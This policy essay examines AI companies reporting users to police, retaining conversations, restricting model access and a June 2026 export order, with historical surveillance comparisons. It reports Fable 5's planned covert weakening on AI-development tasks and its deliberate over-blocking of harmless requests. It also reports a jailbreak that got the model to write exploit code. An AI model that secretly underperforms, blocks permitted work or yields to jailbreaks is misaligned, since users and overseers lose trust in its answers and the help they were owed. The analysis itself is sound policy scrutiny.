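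Companies can also alert someone other than the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. In May 2026 it introduced a feature that lets users name a trusted contact. If software and a human reviewer both find signs of a serious risk of self-harm, OpenAI alerts the contact without sharing any of the conversation.

Once the police have the conversation, the company can no longer control its use. Prosecutors might use it as evidence that the man was preparing an attack, or charge him simply for writing it. The company can limit this only by sending less. Cheon and colleagues propose that prosecutors should need a judge's separate approval before they use a referred conversation to punish someone for the conversation itself. They model this on a US rule that restricts the use of addiction-treatment records against patients. Under their proposal,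 prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules.

### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended calling the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet the company's threshold, which 1News (2026) gives as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. They banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

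The software and the reviewers had found the right person, but OpenAI had set the threshold for a referral too high. Banning the attacker's account also achieved little, because the attacker had a second one, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

Later that month Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI had adopted more flexible criteria, which it described publicly in April, and that it would have reported the account under them (O'Leary, 2026). She also wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the shooting may not have prompted the change. If the new criteria were already in force before the attack, OpenAI had not applied them to this old case. A company that lowers its reporting threshold should review the users it has recently banned for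 violence.

Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack, since the police would have needed grounds to act eight months before it happened. Critics were angry that the police never had the chance. Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, wrote that "internal review alone is not sufficient", as quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. In April 2026 Sam Altman said he was "deeply sorry".

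British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general also complained that OpenAI would not give the provincial government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI had contacted the national police after the attack. A company can have good reasons to make a government get a court order even for a dead killer's conversations, but it will struggle to persuade people of them if it has just failed to give a warning.

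In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026), two researchers at McGill University, objected that no Canadian regulator knew OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police or had the power to examine it. OpenAI had argued that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for instance if police turned up unannounced at their door. Owen and Hayes thought this argument "not entirely unreasonable", but they did not think a company should make the decision alone.

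They also opposed making police reports the main remedy. A legal duty to report would require companies to inspect and disclose private conversations on a huge scale, and would take effect only when violence was already close. They wanted a regulator that could see companies' reporting thresholds and require them to assess and reduce risks earlier. This would address the complaint about secrecy, but the regulator would still have to decide which users should be reported.

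### The user Anthropic reported

Early on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she was about to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Twenty hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had a new gun (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages and human reviewers then alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

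The Florida woman said she used AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her with making written threats, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Hers was at least the third such chatbot conversation to reach the police since August, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

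Anthropic's decision is easy to defend. The user had named a target and mentioned a gun. A reviewer had no way to tell whether the gun was real, and people could have died if Anthropic had waited to find out.

The criminal charge is harder to justify. Florida's law covers a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (quoted in McArthur, 2022, *Felony or free speech*). Someone who writes only to a chatbot is not addressing another person, although the company's reviewers may read the message. If a court decides that this meets the definition, the company's monitoring will have helped turn a private outburst into a crime. The law also reaches well beyond people with serious plans. McArthur found that at least two dozen children in Lee County had been arrested under it in less than three years.

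The sheriff's office was both the alleged target and the investigator, so it was not a neutral judge of how dangerous the woman was. Sheriff Carmine Marceno used the case to warn that "you are never truly anonymous". Dellinger concluded that Claude is not "a reliable confidant" and that people who treat a chatbot as a therapist should take note.

Some of them, including people who need help, may do so by keeping quiet. Cheon and colleagues warn of this danger but have only indirect evidence for it, such as a fall in visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after the Snowden disclosures.

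It is also unclear which of its rules Anthropic applied, and the company had not commented publicly by early October. Dellinger pointed to an exception for emergencies in Anthropic's policy on government requests. Cheon and colleagues read that exception as covering only replies to a request, and consider the relevant rule to be the much broader clause in the privacy policy, which also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. A user who wanted to know in advance what Anthropic might report would have had the same difficulty telling which rule applied.

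### Why most alarms are false

People judge both cases with some knowledge of what happened next, which reviewers don't have. Almost everyone whose conversation reviewers read is harmless, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its software flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. That is 90 planners and about 100,000 harmless users, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Reviewers then report 95% of the flagged planners to the police and dismiss 99% of the flagged harmless users. The police receive about 86 correct reports and 1,000 false ones, so about 12 of every 13 people reported are harmless.

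After an attack like the one at Tumbler Ridge, a company will want to lower its threshold. It can make the software more sensitive or tell reviewers to report more of what they see. The figures for both changes are also invented.

| Version | Conversations staff read | Planners reported | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | About 100,000 | 86 | 1,000 |
| Software flags 95% of planners and 0.5% of others | About 500,000 | 90 | 5,000 |
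| Reviewers report 99% of planners and 5% of others | About 100,000 | 89 | 5,000 |

Either change gets a handful more planners reported, but it also sends the police to 4,000 more harmless people, or roughly 1,000 for each extra planner. Many people would accept that trade-off if each planner would otherwise kill eight people, but the police can't stop every attack they hear about, and a mistaken report can end in an armed confrontation or a criminal charge.

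The example probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. The harmless people whom a careful reviewer still reports are those whose messages most resemble a real plan, such as someone in a mental health crisis or a writer who asks for realistic detail. False reports therefore fall on a small group, some of whom badly need a place to talk.

With a lower threshold for reporting users, a company misses fewer real threats but reports more harmless people. To reduce both kinds of mistake, it needs better evidence, which often means reading more of the user's history. It can also respond to doubtful cases in ways that do less harm when it is wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would share less information that someone could misuse. A novelist flagged by mistake would get less detail about weapons, which is much better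 than a visit from armed police. But this would do little to stop an attacker who already has a gun.

Companies publish too little for anyone to work out their error rates. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but gave no breakdown, so the total could include 190 real threats or ten. Publishing the outcomes of referrals would help, though such data is mostly missing for banks' suspicious activity reports. Charges are an imperfect measure of whether a threat was real, since the Florida case shows that a person can be charged for words alone. Independent reviewers could also sample the cases that staff dismissed to estimate how many dangerous users the company misses.

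### Eight conditions for a referral

Cheon and colleagues propose eight conditions for deciding whether a proactive referral is justified. Most come from US rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: federal medical privacy rules, the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for psychotherapists. A referral that lacks a "required" condition is unjustified. A "presumptive" condition allows narrow exceptions that the company has announced in advance, and a "recommended" condition gives the user extra protection.

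The table applies the conditions to both cases, as far as the public facts allow.

| Condition | Strength | Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Florida, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is of serious physical harm | Required | Probably met | Met |
| The harm is about to happen | Presumptive | Disputed within OpenAI | Apparently met |
| The person, place or group at risk is identifiable | Presumptive | No target is publicly known | Met |
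| A human decides, based on facts in the conversation and on factors published in advance | Required | Staff decided, but OpenAI had not published the factors | Staff decided, but Anthropic had not published the factors |
| The recipient suits the risk, so self-harm does not go to the police | Recommended | No referral | Met |
| The company sends only what is necessary and discloses what kinds of data it sends | Required | No referral | Unclear how much Anthropic sent |
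| The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish its author | Recommended | No referral | No such control, and the charge is for the messages |
| The company explains its criteria and procedure in advance, and tells the user after the danger has passed | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | No referral | Anthropic had published the situations but not the procedure |

The Florida referral does well on the facts of the threat, but Tumbler Ridge is harder to judge. Cheon and colleagues would allow an exception for someone who reveals concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for an attack, without naming a date or a target, provided a human first confirms that the person intends to attack and realistically could. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker described violent scenarios to ChatGPT but no preparations, OpenAI would have made the same decision under the eight conditions.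 Even good criteria will miss some killers because they don't reveal enough.

None of the six companies in the study publishes the facts that decide a referral, so each fails a required condition every time it reports anyone. Taken literally, the conditions imply that Anthropic should not have reported the Florida threat. It makes more sense to use the first three conditions to judge a particular report and the others to judge whether the company handles this power fairly. A company that has not published its criteria should still report a credible threat, and then publish them.

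Companies can publish the criteria without telling attackers much. Cheon and colleagues ask companies to disclose only which facts matter, such as a target, a weapon and a time, which most people could already guess. An attacker who hides these details from the model will also get less useful help from it.

### What companies tell users

Cheon and two coauthors compared the conditions with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks of violence, and only OpenAI stated that people make the decision. No company required an identifiable target. Five of the six generally notify users when a government asks for their data, but none promised to tell users when it had reported them on its own initiative.

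Even OpenAI's limit is uncertain. The company's safety notice states the limit, but its privacy policy, updated later, also allows it to share data with governments to protect its property. OpenAI does not say which document takes priority. If the privacy policy does, none of the six companies limits referrals to violence. OpenAI could settle this by adding a sentence to the policy, and a suspicious user can reasonably ask why it hasn't.

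All three evaluators agreed on 41 of 48 judgements. Since they were all authors and followed the same guidelines, their agreement shows that they applied their standard consistently, but it doesn't show that the standard is right. The study also covers only what companies write, which can differ from what they do. Anthropic's documents don't promise that a human will review a case before the company reports it, but in Florida, according to the investigators, humans did review the case first.

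### Less intrusive monitoring

Reporting someone to the police requires looking at what that person wrote, but much other monitoring does not. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that looks for patterns across many conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, the model describes each group, and Clio discards groups that contain too few people. An analyst might learn, without reading any individual conversation, that hundreds of accounts are requesting nearly identical spam.

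Monitoring conversations in groups works for coordinated abuse, but it won't find a lone attacker, whose conversation would be lost in a large group or discarded with a small one. Software still processes every conversation. To ban spammers, the company also has to trace a group back to individual accounts, so users' privacy depends on who is allowed to do that.

A company can also delete conversations quickly. Anthropic gave some business customers "zero data retention", meaning that it did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Since 9 June 2026 they have had to give that up to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which Anthropic calls Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for these models on every platform that offers them. Ordinary subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

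Anthropic says it keeps users' requests because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, and a spying campaign may split its work into many innocent-looking tasks. Software can detect either only by comparing requests, so the company has to keep them long enough to compare.

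Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Some organisations can also hold their own encryption keys and see records of access to their data.

In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, the lawyer Richard Lutkus (2026) objected on behalf of professionals who owe their clients secrecy. He argued, correctly, that these protections are not equivalent to retaining no data. A law firm may have promised its clients that nobody else would hold their documents, and retention breaks that promise even with a good access log. The firm can keep using Anthropic's older models, which are still available without retention, but then it can't use the most capable ones.

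Some of his other complaints are weaker. He called the change quiet, but Anthropic had included it in the models' announcement. He also wrote that many organisations had used Fable wrongly believing that Anthropic kept nothing, yet he explains in the same article that Anthropic's servers reject requests for Fable from any organisation with zero retention switched on.

Programmers also worried about how long Anthropic could keep their data. A user on the forum Hacker News pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", and that an AI coding agent may send it a company's entire codebase. The user concluded that Anthropic could keep data as long as it liked. That is an overstatement, because Anthropic limits the exceptions to safety investigations and legal duties. But Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum, and Anthropic sets no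 maximum for data under investigation. Stating a maximum and requiring a senior employee to approve any extension would answer most of this objection.

Customers also received conflicting information about where the data goes. In a launch announcement quoted on Hacker Neus, a copy of the forum, Amazon's cloud service told customers that retained data would leave its security boundary. According to Anthropic's page, the data stays within Amazon's service. The arrangement may have changed since the launch, but a hospital that has to account for its patients' records needs to know clearly where they are kept.

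Keeping conversations for thirty days is long enough to catch someone who tries hundreds of prompts in an afternoon, but too short to reveal a plan that develops over a year. A company that deleted everything on that schedule would have had no conversations to give the police after Tumbler Ridge. A sensible compromise is to delete unflagged conversations quickly and set a longer, fixed limit for those that led to a ban for violence.

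An access log helps only if someone independent of the reviewers checks it. It can reveal that an employee looked up a former partner, and it lets customers challenge unexplained access to their files. It does not prevent the company's leaders from deciding to use the data for a new purpose, because staff who carry out that decision would be following the rules.

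## Restricting who can use a model and what it will do

By the time a company reports a user to the police, its model may already have given that person dangerous help. Restricting access prevents that help, but also affects people who have done nothing wrong.

### Forms of restriction

The simplest restriction is to have a model refuse certain requests. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its strongest model, Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model but with more safeguards. Anthropic blocks Fable from helping with ransomware or the sabotage of power and water systems. Until Anthropic has better ways to recognise legitimate users, it also blocks work that both attackers and defenders do, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). It intends to allow debugging and other routine work.

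Fable's filter deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

A company can also pass a risky request to a weaker model. When Fable's filters flag a question about cyberattacks or biology, the older Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. More than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

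Other restrictions depend on who the user is.

| Restriction | What it can prevent | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Help with a particular dangerous task | Defenders, teachers and programmers whose requests look similar |
| Weaker model for some requests | The strongest model's help on a dangerous subject | Nobody completely, but harmless users get worse answers |
| Vetted access for professionals | Anonymous use of the riskiest functions | Students, independent researchers and people who can't or won't show documents |
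| Release to chosen organisations | Attacks with a new capability before defenders have prepared | Everyone who isn't on the list, including small software makers |
| Ban by country | Use from hostile states, unless the user disguises their location | Harmless residents of those states |
| Ban by nationality | Use by citizens of hostile states wherever they live | Harmless foreigners, including a company's own staff |

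### ChatGPT's unannounced switching

In September 2025, ChatGPT users found that a model they had not chosen was answering some of their messages. A user called Lex published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which dates the discovery to 27 September. According to The Decoder, Lex found that OpenAI was sending questions about the chatbot's personality, and even harmless emotional messages, to a stricter model.

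Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI had started testing the system. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley said each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". But people who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask.

OpenAI had made part of the plan public on 2 September. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would "soon" send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. The only example it gave was a user showing signs of acute distress, but Turley described a much wider category, "sensitive and emotional topics". Users were right that OpenAI had started testing this change to the service without telling them.

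OpenAI had a good reason to treat these conversations differently. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model affirm destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. That figure is for an update to the default model, so it doesn't measure the benefit of switching people to another one.

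Even if the switch helped, it didn't have to be secret. A prominent warning could feel like a rejection to someone in crisis, but OpenAI could have put the model's name in small type beside each answer. Some users complained that the switching was patronising. A label wouldn't satisfy those who object to OpenAI overriding their choice, but it would let them see when that happens.

### Fable's hidden limits

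Anthropic went further with Fable. The model's system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model on 9 June 2026, disclosed that Anthropic would deliberately weaken Fable's help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. The user would not be told. Anthropic listed three ways of doing this: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes, or giving the model a small amount of extra training.

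A blog post by Jonathon Ready drew wider attention to the passage, and researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic partly conceded on 10 June. The company kept the restriction but said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it does with requests about cyberattacks.

Anthropic had a practical argument for secrecy, quoted in Willison (2026). People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic thought that with an invisible one it could target requests more narrowly, release the model sooner and block fewer harmless requests. It later called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests.

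The argument failed partly because hiding the limits gave researchers reason to doubt every answer on the subject. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a researcher who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened it or the model had made a mistake. Researchers also couldn't report false positives they didn't know about, so nobody outside Anthropic could check its claim that there would be few.

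The choice of subject made matters worse. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own, but those developers are also its competitors. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using the model for its own AI research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies. Anthropic could have had both safety and commercial motives, but it hid the limits that most directly protected its business while telling users when it blocked requests about cyberattacks and biology, where the danger to the public is clearer.

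Nathan Lambert, who develops open models and writes Interconnects, found the visible filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. He objected to a model that became less intelligent without notice. He praised the quick reversal but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison also welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

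A company can keep the details of how a filter works secret and still tell users when it has blocked a request. This helps attackers a little, since they can rephrase the request, but honest users need to know so that they can complain or use something else. Silent limits are easier to justify when they target a particular suspect during an investigation, if the company sets an end date and lets an outsider check the record.

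### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners.

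Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) reports that the model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. It calls the restricted release responsible, but objects that a private company was deciding alone whose systems to defend first. The partners mostly make widely used software, but the makers of medical devices and industrial controls might need the help just as much. An attacker who knew those systems well could use a similar model against them.

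In *Cut Off*, Leicht notes that the publicly listed partners were all US organisations, and fears that the world will divide into countries with the best AI and countries without it. He accepts that the security concerns are real, but points out that companies have other reasons to limit access. Advanced models need scarce computing power, and rivals can train cheaper models on an advanced model's answers. A restriction justified on safety grounds may therefore also save a company money or protect it from competitors.

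Anthropic answered part of the charge in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme's expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also expected many rivals to have models of this strength within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, leaving defenders little time to prepare.

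The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that early access helped defenders, though Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking and repairing flaws. The evidence that secrecy was necessary is weaker. Anthropic didn't publish how often the model reported flaws that weren't there, and the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models. A flaw is easier to find once someone has described it, so Aisle's result doesn't show that those models could have found all 10,000.

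The programme's small scale supports the critics. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had them after the expansion.

However, Anthropic released the model's other abilities to the public as Fable nine weeks after it announced Mythos. By November, Anthropic was inviting security teams and life scientists to apply for the less restricted version (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap is much larger for security work that Fable refuses, and qualified defenders who can't pass the vetting lose the most.

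### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, let defenders apply from the start. Applicants can prepare for published criteria, which gives them a fairer chance than waiting for an invitation. In May 2026, vetted members got fewer refusals when they analysed malicious software or tested repairs. OpenAI continued to block requests to steal passwords or break into other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for a smaller group, differed from the ordinary model mainly by refusing fewer security tasks, and OpenAI didn't expect it to be much more capable.

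Individuals have to show government ID and pass a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a secret stored on a physical device such as a USB key. The device signs a random number to prove that it holds the secret. It signs only for the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything that works on the real site.

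The identity check does little good if criminals can take over a verified account. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) connects the passkey requirement with phishing and the trade in stolen accounts. Unlike a password, the secret in a hardware key can't be copied and sold to many buyers. The requirement protects less against a member who willingly lends someone a key.

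Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that hardware keys may be unavailable in some countries and awkward for people with limited dexterity or vision. They also complicate automated work, since a person may have to be present to log in. A member who loses every key and recovery code may lose their account, because OpenAI switches off recovery by email and text message.

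Members who don't comply return to ordinary ChatGPT access. This penalty is proportionate because it removes only the functions that the key protects. OpenAI could shut out fewer people by lending keys to approved researchers who can't afford them and accepting another secure method from those who can't use them.

### The June 2026 export order

The US government imposed a much broader restriction three days after Fable's release. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

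Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon then called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

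The written order barring foreign nationals from both models arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could block connections from particular countries, but it couldn't tell whether a user in Texas was a US citizen, so it shut out everyone. Willison, whose script was testing the service about every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

It was the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said the government had sent a vague letter and otherwise provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

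Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She said the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

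Fable is Mythos with safeguards added, so officials could reasonably worry that a method that got past one safeguard might get past others. Amazon had money at stake in Anthropic's success, which makes its warning harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. But a nationality rule was a poor solution. If Anthropic had been able to apply it, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while a foreign engineer at Anthropic would have lost access to the model that needed fixing.

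On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. The article also mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak, but its sources for this are anonymous.

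### Safety as a reason people can believe

The order made it easier to suspect that "safety" was a pretext. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That is a wider aim than fixing a jailbreak. One person told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would learn not to cross the White House.

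The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments can use the same controls to reduce risk and to discipline companies. This is a reasonable concern, but no public evidence shows that officials invented the security problem or issued the order to punish Anthropic. They may have overreacted to a real report and then corrected themselves, or they may have used the shutdown to win concessions. Because the government withheld its reasons, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and rumours spread, including one that connected the order with Anthropic's identity checks.

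Anthropic also had a subtler credibility problem. It had told the public that Mythos was exceptionally dangerous, then argued that a jailbreak of Fable, the public version, was minor. Both statements can be true, since the jailbreak did not unlock the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. But to get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and admitted that the filter also stops more harmless coding requests. Users therefore lost some help with work that Anthropic describes as routine defence.

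None of this measures how the wider public reacted, since the reactions on record come mostly from companies, officials and specialists.

A government that wants people to believe its reasons should publish as much of its evidence as it safely can, apply the same test to every company and say when the restriction will end. If publishing the evidence would help attackers, an independent court or technical panel could examine it in private. An emergency may justify acting first, but officials can still give written reasons within days.

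Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that could supply part of the test. It considers how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing rates zero, regardless of the other three factors. In December 2021, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw would have rated as serious if no other tool could find it. It would rate zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic drafted the scale after its own dispute, with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so an independent body should test it before a government relies on it.

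### When misusers go elsewhere

The same comparison with existing tools matters for any restriction, because people can switch to an open-weight model. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a service, and monitoring alone stops 40 of them. The company then adds an identity check, and 50 of the 100 leave for an open-weight model. The company now stops 80% of the 50 who stay, which is 40 people, the same number as before.

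Even with these invented figures, the check could still reduce harm, depending on what the 50 can do with the other model. If each person who succeeds on the original service causes one unit of harm, monitoring alone leads to 60 units, because 60 people succeed. With the check, ten people succeed on the service and cause ten units, and the 50 who left cause as much harm as their new model allows.

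| Harm each leaver can do, compared with the original model | Monitoring alone | With the identity check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 |
| 20% | 60 | 20 |
| 50% | 60 | 35 |
| 80% | 60 | 50 |
| The same | 60 | 60 |
| 20% more | 60 | 70 |

The check prevents two-thirds of the harm if the open-weight model is only a fifth as useful for the attack, and none if the two models are equally useful. It can even increase the harm, because a weaker model that refuses nothing may help an attacker more than a stronger one that often refuses.

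Whether the check reduces harm also depends on how many people leave. If the open-weight model is 80% as useful, the check reduces harm as long as no more than 66 of the 100 leave. If the model is less than 60% as useful, the check reduces harm even if all 100 leave. Some people will give up because running a large model takes expensive equipment or a willing hosting service. They belong in the table's first row.

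The calculation omits both the company's loss of oversight over people who leave and the burden on honest users, who also go through the check. If the service has a million honest users and 2% leave, it loses 20,000 harmless customers, and many of those who stay will have shown a passport with no safety benefit.

The benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve. The Stimson Center cites Lambert's estimate that these models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. A check that prevented 40 units of harm when a model was new might prevent very little a year later, while honest users would still have to go through it. The company should regularly give the same dangerous tasks to its own model and to the best open-weight one. Once the open-weight model does equally well on a task, the company has little reason to keep requiring a passport for it.

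## Preventing a safeguard from being put to other uses

A company that stops asking for passports may still hold the data it collected, and someone may find a new use for that data. This would be function creep, the later use of a system or its data for a purpose other than the one announced. Critics of AI safeguards often predict it, and surveillance disputes since the 1990s offer some evidence of whether such predictions come true.

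The famous disputes are more useful for comparing protections than for measuring function creep. They can't show how often it happens, because they are not a fair sample. The risk can look larger than it is because databases that officials use as promised and then delete rarely make the news, or smaller because undiscovered reuse doesn't either.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave the government a way to listen. Each chip would have its own secret key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of it. At the start of a call, the phone would send a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority to wiretap could obtain both halves, decrypt the block and listen.

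An official who wanted to listen illegally would have needed help from both agencies, but both belonged to the executive branch. Many people did not trust the arrangement. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of respondents opposed the chip after hearing what it did.

That year the cryptographer Matt Blaze also found a way around it. The receiving chip tested each block with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. The call would then go through, but the police could not decrypt it.

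Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996, so nobody found out whether officials would have misused the keys.

### The Snowden disclosures

Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 revealed function creep. The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not what people said. Phone companies had created the records to run their networks and bill customers. The government relied on a section of the PATRIOT Act that let it demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and a secret court had agreed that the section could cover everyone's calls.

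In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not allow this, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The act had always limited what the government could demand, but the public could not challenge an interpretation it had never seen.

A different programme collected foreigners' communications for intelligence purposes, and the FBI could search some of them. A court opinion released in 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including some for information about people arrested during protests. The FBI said it had since tightened its procedures.

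### Whether the disclosures changed what people read

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether news of the surveillance put people off reading about sensitive subjects. Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from a list of terrorism keywords used by the US Department of Homeland Security.

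The analysis fits one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

views = *a* + *b* × (months since the start) + *c* × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + *d* × (months since the disclosures)

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the original monthly trend, *c* is the sudden change in June 2013, and *d* is the change in the monthly trend after that. Penney left out the article on Hamas, whose traffic had soared during two wars in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles had been rising by 41,421 a month (*b*). They dropped at once by 693,617 (*c*), or just under 25%. The monthly trend then changed by −67,513 (*d*), so views fell by about 26,000 a month.

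Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell that June, by 15%. Penney therefore attributes at least ten percentage points of the drop in views of the sensitive articles to something specific to them.

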